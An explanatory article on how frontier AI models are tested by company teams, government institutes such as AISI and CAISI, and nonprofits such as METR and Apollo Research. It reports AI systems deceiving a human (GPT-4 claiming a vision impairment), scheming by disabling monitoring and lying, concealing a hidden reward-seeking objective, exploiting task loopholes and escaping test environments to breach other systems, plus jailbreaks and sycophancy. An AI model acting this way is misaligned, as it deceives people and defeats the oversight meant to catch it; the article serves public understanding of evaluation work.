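# Outside evaluators and in-house auditing of frontier AI models

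## Who tests frontier models, and how outside testing began

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, test them for abilities that could do serious harm, such as helping someone break into a power company's computers or make a biological weapon. They also test for misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour the developer did not intend. Company staff do most of this work. Since 2023, some of the companies have also let government institutes, nonprofits and a few outside firms test their models. Safety testing relies on companies working with outsiders voluntarily, as Axios pointed out in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), so for the most part the companies can end this access whenever they like.

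### What a safety evaluation is

An evaluation starts from a question, such as whether a model could help an attacker get into a computer system. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, often turns that question into a "capture the flag" task, a format explained in its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The testers hide a "flag" inside a target system, connect the model to software that lets it use tools and recover from errors, and set it to look for the flag. Scoring is easy because the model either finds the flag or doesn't, and the results over many tasks give a success rate.

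The rate at which a model finds flags means little alone, so AISI compares it with the rates of human experts, novices or other models. The testers then judge whether a model that finds this many flags makes a real attack more likely. To do that, they need an account of how such an attack would go and which step the model would make easier. Ideally, they would also have a capability threshold, a level of ability fixed in advance at which somebody has to act. AISI was still working these out when it wrote.

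A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. AISI found that performance varied greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a model that fails in one area may still succeed in another. A low score may also mean that the testers did too little elicitation, which is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, for instance through better prompts, better tools or extra training on the kind of task being tested. AISI admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to find the limit of a model's abilities. It also thought the science was too young for anyone to certify a system as safe. Two competent teams could therefore test the same model for the same ability and reach different conclusions, which is one reason it matters who does the testing.

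In-house auditing is safety testing and review of a model or of company practice by the developer's own staff. An outside evaluator is an organization that tests a developer's models or reviews its safety claims, and that the developer neither owns nor governs. Pre-deployment testing takes place before a model's public release. Testers often work on a checkpoint, a saved version of the model from some point in its training, and the version customers use may be later and more capable.

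When developers release a model, they publish a system card that reports their tests and describes the model's safeguards. In the card for GPT-4.5, for example, OpenAI (2025) wrote that its evaluations had found no significant increase in safety risk over existing models. In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues that the risk from its models is acceptable.

### Measuring, reviewing and auditing

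People use the word "audit" loosely for three different jobs. The one just described, measuring what a model can do, requires access to the model but, in principle, no knowledge of the company behind it.

Outside evaluators also review developers' arguments about risk, which is different work from testing models. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automating research and development, because the model could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. The nonprofit METR reviewed that argument. Most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had saturated, meaning that the model scored too near the top for the results to settle the question. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the company therefore rested its conclusion mainly on an internal survey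 of 16 of its own staff. That is a thin basis for a claim about catastrophic risk. More tests of the model would not have exposed this weakness, because it lies in the company's reasoning.

Auditing in the strict sense asks whether a company does what its own rules, or the law, require. A company could skip checks that its policy requires and still release a model that scores as harmless on every test. AVERI, an organisation launched in January 2026 under Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants audits of this kind to become normal. Its founding framework, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), argues that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether developers' safety claims are accurate and whether their practices meet the relevant standards. The framework therefore counts checking claims as auditing too, so there is no sharp line between testing and auditing. Illinois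 has since passed a law requiring compliance audits. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries of them.

A reader who confuses these jobs may hear that a respected body "looked at" a model and assume that the body approved the company. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything", and that it had not meant to claim to provide meaningful oversight. AISI's leaders have been just as blunt about their own tests. "In-house auditing" is a broad label that covers all three jobs when a company's employees do them.

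### The evaluators

Company safety teams see a model earliest and produce most of the published evaluations. They build tests, run them during and after training, and write the system cards and risk reports.

The largest outside evaluators are government institutes. Christina Knight told Lawfare that an AI safety institute is a scientific office with government backing and not necessarily a regulator. Of the ten or so institutes, she counted only the EU's AI Office as a regulator. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, mainly tests whether models can help with cyberattacks or with chemical or biological weapons, whether they can act without human oversight, and how strong developers' safeguards are.

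Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department, and has changed its name twice. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the name on most documents about its testing. NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* now uses that longer name. Its mandate is to lead unclassified tests for national security risks, with a focus on "demonstrable" ones such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. In November 2026 an Associated Press story, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), disclosed that the center's officials, though outside the AI companies, had recently begun giving the White House informal reports.

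Among the nonprofits, METR studies AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, and whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It is funded by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. Apollo Research, which started in London in 2023, concentrates on scheming, in which a model deceives its developer or quietly pursues a goal of its own. SecureBio, an American nonprofit, works on biological risk, and its tests include practical problems that come up in a virology laboratory.

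Commercial firms do related work. One of them, Gray Swan, joined AISI in an exercise in which people attacked AI agents to make them misbehave. The exercise found 62,000 vulnerabilities, according to Beaumont (2025) in *Our 2025 year in review*. Developers also bring in individual experts as red teamers, who attack a model to find its faults. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) names dozens of them.

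### From one test to many

The best-known early outside test was of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR, to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a small amount of money, could make more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, and hiding its traces on its current server.

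In one task that became famous, GPT-4 asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was one and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker gave it the answer.

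ARC found that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their own. But ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task), and it never had access to the version OpenAI released, which could process more text at once and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both fine-tuning and access to the released version. The public therefore got a finding about earlier versions, in a document written by OpenAI, just as OpenAI began selling a stronger one. Much of the later debate about outside testing concerns these same problems.

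Governments became involved the same year. Britain launched AISI in November 2023, around the first international AI Safety Summit, and the United States set up its own institute after an executive order by President Biden. ARC's evaluation team became METR, a separate nonprofit, in December. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies committed to identifying, assessing and managing the risks of their models. That August, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced voluntary memoranda under which Anthropic and OpenAI would give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. In *Our First Year*, Ilott and Leung reported that the British institute had tested 16 models and run several joint exercises with the Americans in its first year. They insisted that its results were not "government safety certificates".

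Outside testing became routine in 2025. METR's list of its model evaluations has one entry for 2023, three for 2024 and nine for 2025. METR did six of those nine in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic; the other three covered Chinese models, which it tested without help from their makers. AISI had tested more than 30 models by the end of that year. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on models still unreleased. It also announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the companies with agreements.

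In 2026 the work began to shift away from model evaluations. METR's list has only two for that year, but its *Updates* page records four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. METR also ran a broader exercise on the AI agents that companies use internally, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies allowed it more non-public information and more editorial freedom than outside evaluators had previously had. METR concluded that such agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments" (copies running without the company's permission), but not ones that could withstand serious efforts to stop them.

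By autumn some outsiders were working inside the companies as embedded evaluators, with access resembling an employee's. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents, and METR published an account in October. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme the company announced in November looked much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

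Outside testing has not grown steadily. In September, Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would not let AISI test their new models. If so, it would be the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had still not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

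### What an outsider might add

AISI argues that outside evaluators have no conflict of interest and give a fuller picture of a model than its developer may get alone. AISI is itself an outside evaluator, so it has a stake in this argument, and both claims need checking. Company staff know their model best and have access to it for longest. Outsiders, with less knowledge and less time, may simply repeat the company's tests and miss the same problems. But an employee who finds something alarming may have no way to tell anyone outside the company.

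OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that research models got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz credited the labs for reporting this, but observed that nobody outside them could have discovered or verified what had happened. More outside evaluators will not change that if they see only what the company's own team has already seen, or may publish only what the company would have published anyway. Their value depends on whether they find and report things that insiders would not.

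## What company teams, government institutes and nonprofits can each do

A company team, a government institute and a nonprofit can be in very different positions even when they run the same test on the same model. The table compares their usual positions on six points, though individual engagements differ from these, sometimes by a lot.

| | Company teams | Government institutes | Nonprofits |
|---|---|---|---|
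| Knowledge of the model | Know its training, its earlier versions and the people who built it | Know what the developer shares, and how rival models did on the same tests | Much the same as government institutes |
| Access | Weights, training data and many checkpoints | Mostly inputs and outputs, sometimes with safeguards removed | Mostly inputs and outputs, with more in a few cases |
| Time | Months, during training and after release | Days or weeks before release, longer afterwards | Days or weeks before release, no limit on public models |
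| Specialist knowledge | How the model works; little that is classified | Classified knowledge of weapons and attackers | One field or method, such as virology or scheming |
| Power to act | Can retrain the model or delay it, if management agrees | Little of their own, though the state behind them may act | Advice and publicity |
| Reasons to look away | Sales, competition, loyalty to colleagues | Political pressure, the need to keep access | The need to keep access and funding |

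### Company teams

A developer's safety staff work alongside the people who made the model. They can test successive checkpoints during training to see whether a worrying behaviour has grown. If it has, they can look through the training data for a cause and ask a colleague to change something. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, treats outside testing as a complement to internal work, not a replacement for it. One would expect that view from a group that speaks for the companies, but working inside the company does give safety staff an advantage.

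For example, early versions of Claude Opus 4, a model Anthropic released in May 2025, followed plainly harmful instructions if these came in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business writes for a model it uses. According to Anthropic's system card, staff had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. Later versions behaved much better. An outsider with a good set of prompts could have found the behaviour, but only someone inside the company could have discovered that the data was missing, and only the company could put it back.

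The general value of this kind of access is hard to measure because nobody knows for certain what there is to find in a real model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, an experiment at Anthropic, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by building a model with a fault they had chosen themselves. Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a second model that scores its answers in place of a human judge. Reward models have quirks. One might, for example, score recipes higher when they contain chocolate. The researchers invented 52 such quirks, trained a model on made-up documents describing them, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited others that it had encountered only in the documents, so it seemed to have learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The researchers also trained it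 to conceal this aim when asked about it.

Four teams that did not know how the model had been trained then had three days to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective. They searched the data, provoked the model with unusual prompts, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into pieces that people can often interpret. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its answers, and did not find the objective.

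This experiment is the clearest evidence for the value of access, but it involved only four teams, and the one failure could have been bad luck. The set-up also favoured anyone who could search the training data, because it contained documents that more or less stated the answer. A fault that arises by accident may leave no such documents behind. More importantly for comparing insiders with outsiders, the successful teams had an insider's access but didn't know how this model came about, so employment was not what helped them. An outside evaluator with the same weights and data might have done as well, so the company could share this part of its advantage if it wanted to.

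Nobody outside can remove the company team's conflict of interest, however. Its employer has usually spent a great deal on the model, has competitors about to release theirs, and pays the people who decide whether a test result is worrying. This conflict need not involve dishonesty. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and endorsed whatever they said, and withdrew it within days. The company wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off before the launch. But the standard evaluations and user trials looked good, and OpenAI went ahead. The testers had enough access and knowledge to notice the problem, but they did not make the final decision.

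#### What companies report

An outsider who cannot test a model can still read what the company publishes about its own tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses a checklist called STREAM to assess what three system cards from spring 2025 disclosed about chemical and biological tests. The cards were for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least two analysts scored most of the tests separately, all three authors then settled disagreements, and the companies had a chance to object.

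Of 23 criteria, at least one of the cards fully met eight and at least one partly met another eight. No card met the remaining seven, even in part. Among these were some of the things a sceptical reader would most want:

- an example of a question from the test
- full details of how the testers tried to get the best performance out of the model
- the results that would have led the company to a different conclusion.

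Any single test usually fell well short of the best practice across the three companies. Even counting criteria met only in part, the Gemini card met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any test, and the Claude card met at most 11 of 23.

The omissions can change what a result appears to mean. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but not with people, so readers learned little beyond the fact that it had improved. When Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts, the model did better than the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, though the humans had taken a harder version of one of the six. Anthropic's card described a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions" without giving an example, so readers could not tell whether the model was recalling facts or planning something.

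The study is limited because it measures reporting, and a company may run a good test and describe it badly. STREAM also came out after the three cards, so the companies could not have been trying to meet it. On the other hand, the study covers these cards because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published nothing, or too little to compare.

Even public results often fail to support the conclusions drawn from them. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which implies that they could not yet do so. But o3 did well on all four biological tests in the system card, and matched or beat human experts on three. OpenAI did not explain why those scores indicated that the model was below the threshold, or what scores would have indicated that it was above. Google DeepMind also gave no threshold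 for its biological tests. Either company may still have been right about its model.

Weak elicitation adds to the doubt. On part of a test of AI research skills, Anthropic got 0.21 from one version of Claude Sonnet, while METR had previously got 0.51 from the same version. Nothing suggests that Anthropic meant to get a low score. But a low score is convenient for a developer, and a team under pressure to ship has less reason than others to ask whether it should have tried harder to raise it.

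### Government institutes

Secret knowledge is the most distinctive thing a state can add. The UK AI Security Institute notes that describing in detail how an attack would unfold often requires highly sensitive information about how the harm could be caused and who might cause it. A company can check whether its model explains a step in making a pathogen, but it may not know whether actual groups have got stuck at that step. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents developers, also lists classified areas among those where outsiders are particularly helpful.

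Government's advantage in working with classified material is easy to exaggerate, though. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, accepts that large-scale work with such material is difficult in private firms, and impossible for the most sensitive kinds. But it argues that much of the work on biological risk needs no security clearance, because testers can measure ordinary skills, such as helping somebody work out why a laboratory procedure failed. The paper's case for government testing rests as much on accountability as on access to classified material. It recommends a bigger role for publicly accountable bodies where a mistake could cause great harm and both companies and private evaluators have other incentives, but government work tends to be expensive and slow to adapt.

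#### Agreements without obligations

State backing can also help an institute get access to models. Under the agreements that CAISI announced in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, it can test models before release, assess them afterwards and do joint research. According to NIST, developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can see what a model can do rather than only how often it refuses. Specialists from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow for testing in classified environments, but few nonprofits could offer a company anything similar.

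CAISI has revised its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described both partnerships as "ongoing" under updated memoranda. NIST said the changes reflect directives from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan, but its announcement does not include the new terms. NIST did say that the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", which means CAISI can tell a company about a flaw, but the company decides what to do about it.

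A month later President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave other parts of the government the leading role in a new kind of testing. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, gives the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Commerce, the department that houses CAISI, has only a consulting role.

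Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" get the model, and can help choose those partners. The partners would use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The testing provisions cover cyber abilities but not biological or chemical weapons. They also state that nothing in them authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported the company's decision three days after the signing.

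The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary scheme would have gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find anything. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that, as the order stands, the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch its errors. The federation proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which do not depend on developers for funding.

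Governments, unlike other testers, can order a company to restrict access to a model, and the American government did so in 2026. Officials were alarmed by a possible jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that researchers had found in Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Quartz (2026), the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access, with about 90 minutes' notice. Anthropic had no workable way to sort its users by nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

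No nonprofit could have done that, and a company's own safety team probably could not have done it so fast. But the directive came from the department, and CAISI's agreements give it no such power. The episode also supports a complaint Carvao (2026) made some weeks earlier in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*. He supports early testing in principle but thinks it becomes risky without legal limits, clear standards, fixed timelines, a right of appeal and protection from political interference.

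#### Political dependence

CAISI's recent history shows why he worries about interference. Its budget is $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In April 2026 the administration removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Representative Khanna (2026), a Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary that many people attributed this to hostility towards Burns's former employer, Anthropic. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Even with good scientists, an institute is poorly placed to judge a company's models if its leadership may depend on the government's quarrels with that company.

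In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while agencies carried out the executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Budd (2026), a Republican, asked the White House to let the center publish as much as possible. CAISI has still released some work. In July, it and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. In November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced that the center was seeking public comment on a draft guide. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the administration's preferred term for AI, and uplift is the extra help a person gets from it.) So CAISI could still publish about methods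 and about a Chinese model, but the public lost mainly its findings on the American models that most Americans use.

AISI has more money and has been more stable, but it depends on two governments because the companies whose models it most needs to test are American. In September, Kelly reported that OpenAI and Anthropic looked set to withhold new models from it. In October, the Telegraph reported a likely reason: the Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, a request it had since dropped. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) repeated the report and noted that neither the companies nor President Trump's representatives had commented. If the report is right, a foreign government was able to block the best-funded institute's access to the most important models, and then restore it, without changing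 any law.

#### Why AISI will not call a system safe

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has declined to declare models safe, although a government institute's money and access to secrets might seem to suit it to that role. One reason is that the science is young, but there are others. Testers cannot check directly whether a model would help somebody cause mass casualties, so they use harmless stand-ins, which may be poor ones. Expert red teaming takes so much labour that testers usually try each scenario only once. Users can later connect a model to new tools or train it further, and then it is no longer quite the system that AISI tested. AISI also expected that models might in future fail a test despite having the ability it measures.

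Short deadlines make these problems worse. AISI described three levels of testing, in which a worrying result at one level triggers the next. Automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. Fuller tests, in which people devise new attacks, take another week or two. Thorough red teaming and studies with human participants can take several more weeks. An institute that gets a model ten days before release will therefore have finished only the automated tests, and AISI cautions against making strong claims from those alone. The institute can report a dangerous ability if it finds one, but it cannot honestly conclude from finding none that the model has none.

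### Nonprofits

At their best, nonprofits contribute a method they have worked on for longer than anyone else, though they lack a company's access to its own models and a government's access to classified information.

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory procedures, shows how a test's designers can find a dangerous improvement that a company's own evaluation missed. OpenAI ran an early version of the test on o3, in a format where the model picks one correct answer from a list. The new model scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1, which suggested that nothing had changed. As Reed and colleagues describe, SecureBio later ran both models in the harder format it recommends, where the model must identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had probably reached its ceiling. OpenAI could not have followed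 SecureBio's recommendation, because it had not yet been published.

METR's best-known contribution is a way to measure how much work a model can do by itself. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a range of mostly software tasks, gave the same tasks to models, and worked out how long a task each model could complete half the time. The method puts models from different companies and years on one scale. Apollo Research specializes in scheming, which is harder to measure. For *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), its researchers gave models a goal, then let them find evidence that their developers wanted something else or were about to replace them. Five of the six models schemed in at least one scenario, for example by trying to switch off a monitoring system or lying about what they had done.

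Thurnherr and colleagues list room to experiment as one advantage of funding independent groups to develop tests. Government agencies spend taxpayers' money, so they tend to avoid methods that may not work. Companies can experiment, but each mostly tests its own models. A nonprofit can build an unusual test, try it on every company's models and publish the results, whatever they are.

Nonprofits can speak most freely about models already on the market, after the developer has decided to release them. Anyone can test these models without asking permission, as METR did with Chinese models. To test a model before release, a nonprofit needs the developer's cooperation and has to accept the developer's conditions.

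Nonprofits are also few and small. The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. The companies see this as a reason to keep expectations modest, though they could fund more of these organisations or give more of them access. Each nonprofit has to choose which models and dangers to study, and it cannot move hundreds of engineers onto a problem as a developer can. It has no legal power to demand a document or delay a release. If a company ignores its advice, the nonprofit can say so in public, as far as its agreement allows, or refuse to work with that company again. Refusing would hurt the nonprofit more than the company, because the nonprofit would lose access that much of its work depends on.

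### Is a competitor an outsider?

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their in-house safety tests on the other's publicly released models. They used the ordinary developer API, but with some safeguards relaxed. Both published their results on the same day in August under the title *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (2025).

Anthropic tested four OpenAI models for flattery, attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and attempts to undermine oversight. It found that o3 behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. In simulations, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated much more readily with people who wanted help making drugs or weapons, or planning attacks. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found that they were good at following their developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but somewhat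 easier to jailbreak than o3. On questions designed to catch models inventing facts, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's models refused far less often but gave more wrong answers.

The findings were substantive, some were unflattering, and each company let the other publish them. Neither company owns or governs the other, so on the definition used here each was an outside evaluator of the other's models. Anthropic was an unusual outside evaluator because it had a company team's skill, staff and computing power, which no nonprofit could match, but only a customer's access to OpenAI's models. It could not look at the training data to find out why GPT-4.1 complied so readily.

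A competitor also has a strong interest in the results. It might exaggerate the dangers of a rival's model to win business, but leniency seems a more serious worry when the testing is mutual. Each company knows that the other is about to publish on its models, so both have a reason to be lenient, and both gain if the public comes to believe that the industry can check itself. The results do not look especially lenient, but nobody outside the two companies chose the tests or checked how the results were reported. The companies may well share some blind spots, since they recruit from the same small profession and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic.

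The rivalry limits access too. Shortly before the results came out, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms of use that restrict competitors, but said it would still allow safety testing. A company may let a rival examine a model that is already on sale, but it is much less likely to hand over an unreleased model, or the weights and training data that helped three of the four teams in Anthropic's experiment, because those are what a competitor would most want. All the models in the exercise were already public, so neither company was still deciding whether to release them.

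## Who chooses what gets tested

An outside evaluator can find faults only where it looks, and somebody else has usually helped decide where it looks. Somebody first decides whether an outside test will take place at all, then chooses the model and the checkpoint, the risks to test for, the evaluator, the date, and the result that would count as worrying. When testing is voluntary, the developer makes most of these choices and the evaluator chooses its methods. Rules adopted since 2025 take some of the choices away from developers, though fewer than one might expect. Bills now before the US Congress would take away more.

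### Testing by invitation

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will assess and control dangerous abilities in their models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes three of these frameworks' commitments to outside testing. Anthropic's policy provides for evaluations "conducted internally and by external parties as appropriate". OpenAI promises to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Google DeepMind includes "external evaluations" in its risk assessments, again "as appropriate".

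The company decides what is appropriate or feasible, because these passages name nobody else to do so. OpenAI's wording is slightly firmer, because an outsider could at least ask whether a qualified evaluator was available. Where the wording is "as appropriate", an outsider has nothing to check, and a company could commission no outside tests of a new model, explain that none was appropriate, and still be following its own policy.

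The developer also decides which model outsiders see. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company by default gives assessors models "intended to be public or production-ready", and gives more access when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, it provided early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards. Such a default leaves out models that a company uses only internally. Some OpenAI models of this kind escaped their test environment in 2026 and, as Charnock and colleagues recount, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Outside tests of OpenAI's next product would not necessarily have covered those models. METR's exercise with four developers that year was an exception, because it assessed companies rather than single models.

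The developer can also control when testing happens. Charnock and colleagues distinguish assessments held at a time the developer chooses, at regular intervals, after a particular event such as an incident, or unannounced at a time the evaluator chooses. They are writing about work on company premises, but the same four options could apply to tests of a model. In ordinary pre-deployment testing, the developer sets both the release date and the day the evaluator gets the model. An evaluator who starts a week before the launch may still find a serious fault, but by then the company has less time to fix it and loses more by delaying the release.

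Developers and evaluators share control more evenly over which risks to test. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of long-running autonomous work, scheming and deception, planning laboratory experiments, and hacking. The evaluators used their own methods within those areas, such as METR's time horizon and SecureBio's virology test. Government institutes also have their own priorities, so a developer working with AISI or CAISI cannot easily steer them away from testing for cyberattack or biological weapons risks.

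Even then, the developer may supply some of the test material. When AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking, its experts tried to get the model to answer malicious requests that OpenAI had provided. They found one attack method that worked across those requests, so supplying them did not spare OpenAI a bad result. If the safeguards had held, though, the test would have been weaker evidence about requests that OpenAI had not thought of.

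The company has almost complete control over what counts as a worrying result, because it writes the thresholds in its framework. An evaluator can report what share of difficult tasks a model completed, but the company decides whether that share is a reason to delay the release.

### What OpenAI asks outsiders to do

OpenAI sorts its work with outsiders into three kinds, which give them very different amounts of freedom. In one kind, independent evaluation, a team uses its own methods to study an open question about a model's abilities and reaches its own conclusion. METR and SecureBio tested GPT-5 this way.

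In a methodology review, outsiders assess an experiment that OpenAI ran itself. The company used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights it published for anyone to download and modify. OpenAI wanted to know whether a malicious user could train the model further until it became dangerous in biology or hacking. Its staff did this training themselves, then spent several weeks sharing the results and details of the method with outside assessors, who recommended improvements. OpenAI adopted some of these, changed the final training process, and published its reasons for rejecting the rest.

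OpenAI says it did not ask outsiders to repeat the experiment because few organisations outside the big laboratories have the necessary computing power and skill. That is plausible, and the reviewers clearly had some effect. But reviewers can only criticise the experiment they are shown. If OpenAI's staff had overlooked a better way to make the model dangerous, a reviewer would have had to think of it without being able to try it.

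The third kind is probing by subject-matter experts. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI invited biology specialists to work through scenarios with a "helpful-only" model, one trained to answer any request, however harmful. They scored how much the model's guidance would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The specialists chose the scenarios, but they contributed opinions to OpenAI's assessment rather than writing their own. An expert's guess about what would help a novice is also weaker evidence than a trial with novices.

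All three kinds are publicly described as outside input, so a reader told only that "external experts" took part cannot tell how much those experts controlled.

In May 2026 OpenAI added advice on how to do the testing, in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). It asks evaluators to state which of three claims they are testing: what a model can do at its best, how well its safeguards resist attack, or how it compares with other models. Each claim calls for a different harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. To find out what a model can do at its best, evaluators should use the strongest set-up that a capable user might reasonably build. To test safeguards, they should include the strongest credible attack. To compare models, they should hold the tasks, scoring and budget fixed and use the same harness, or set of harnesses, for all of them.

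Whoever sets a test's budget and scoring rules can greatly affect the result, even if someone else chose the subject. In one set of AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget. METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, but the estimate fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers threw out the successes that the model had achieved by exploiting loopholes in the tasks.

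The advice is mostly sound, and some of it works against a developer that wants to look harmless. OpenAI asks people who test its models' abilities to run at least a baseline through Codex, its own coding agent, because a bare interface can make a model look weaker than it is in use. This makes the tests depend partly on an OpenAI product, but using Codex will probably raise the scores, and higher scores are more alarming.

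OpenAI also lists what a good report should contain: the claim, the tasks, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods, and checks for cheating and other distortions. The list omits who chose the subject of the test and whether the developer turned down any other subjects. The playbook also leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment, the area where a developer may least want to see an unexpected result.

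### Ten risk areas, four tests

A small calculation shows how much the choice of what to test can matter. Suppose a model might be dangerous in ten areas and has a serious flaw in two of them. Outside evaluators have time to test four areas, and we generously assume that testing a flawed area always finds the flaw.

If somebody draws the four areas at random, there are C(10,4) = 210 possible sets of four. To miss both flaws, all four areas must come from the eight sound ones, and there are C(8,4) = 70 such sets. The chance of reaching at least one flaw is therefore

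1 − C(8,4)/C(10,4) = 1 − 70/210 = 2/3.

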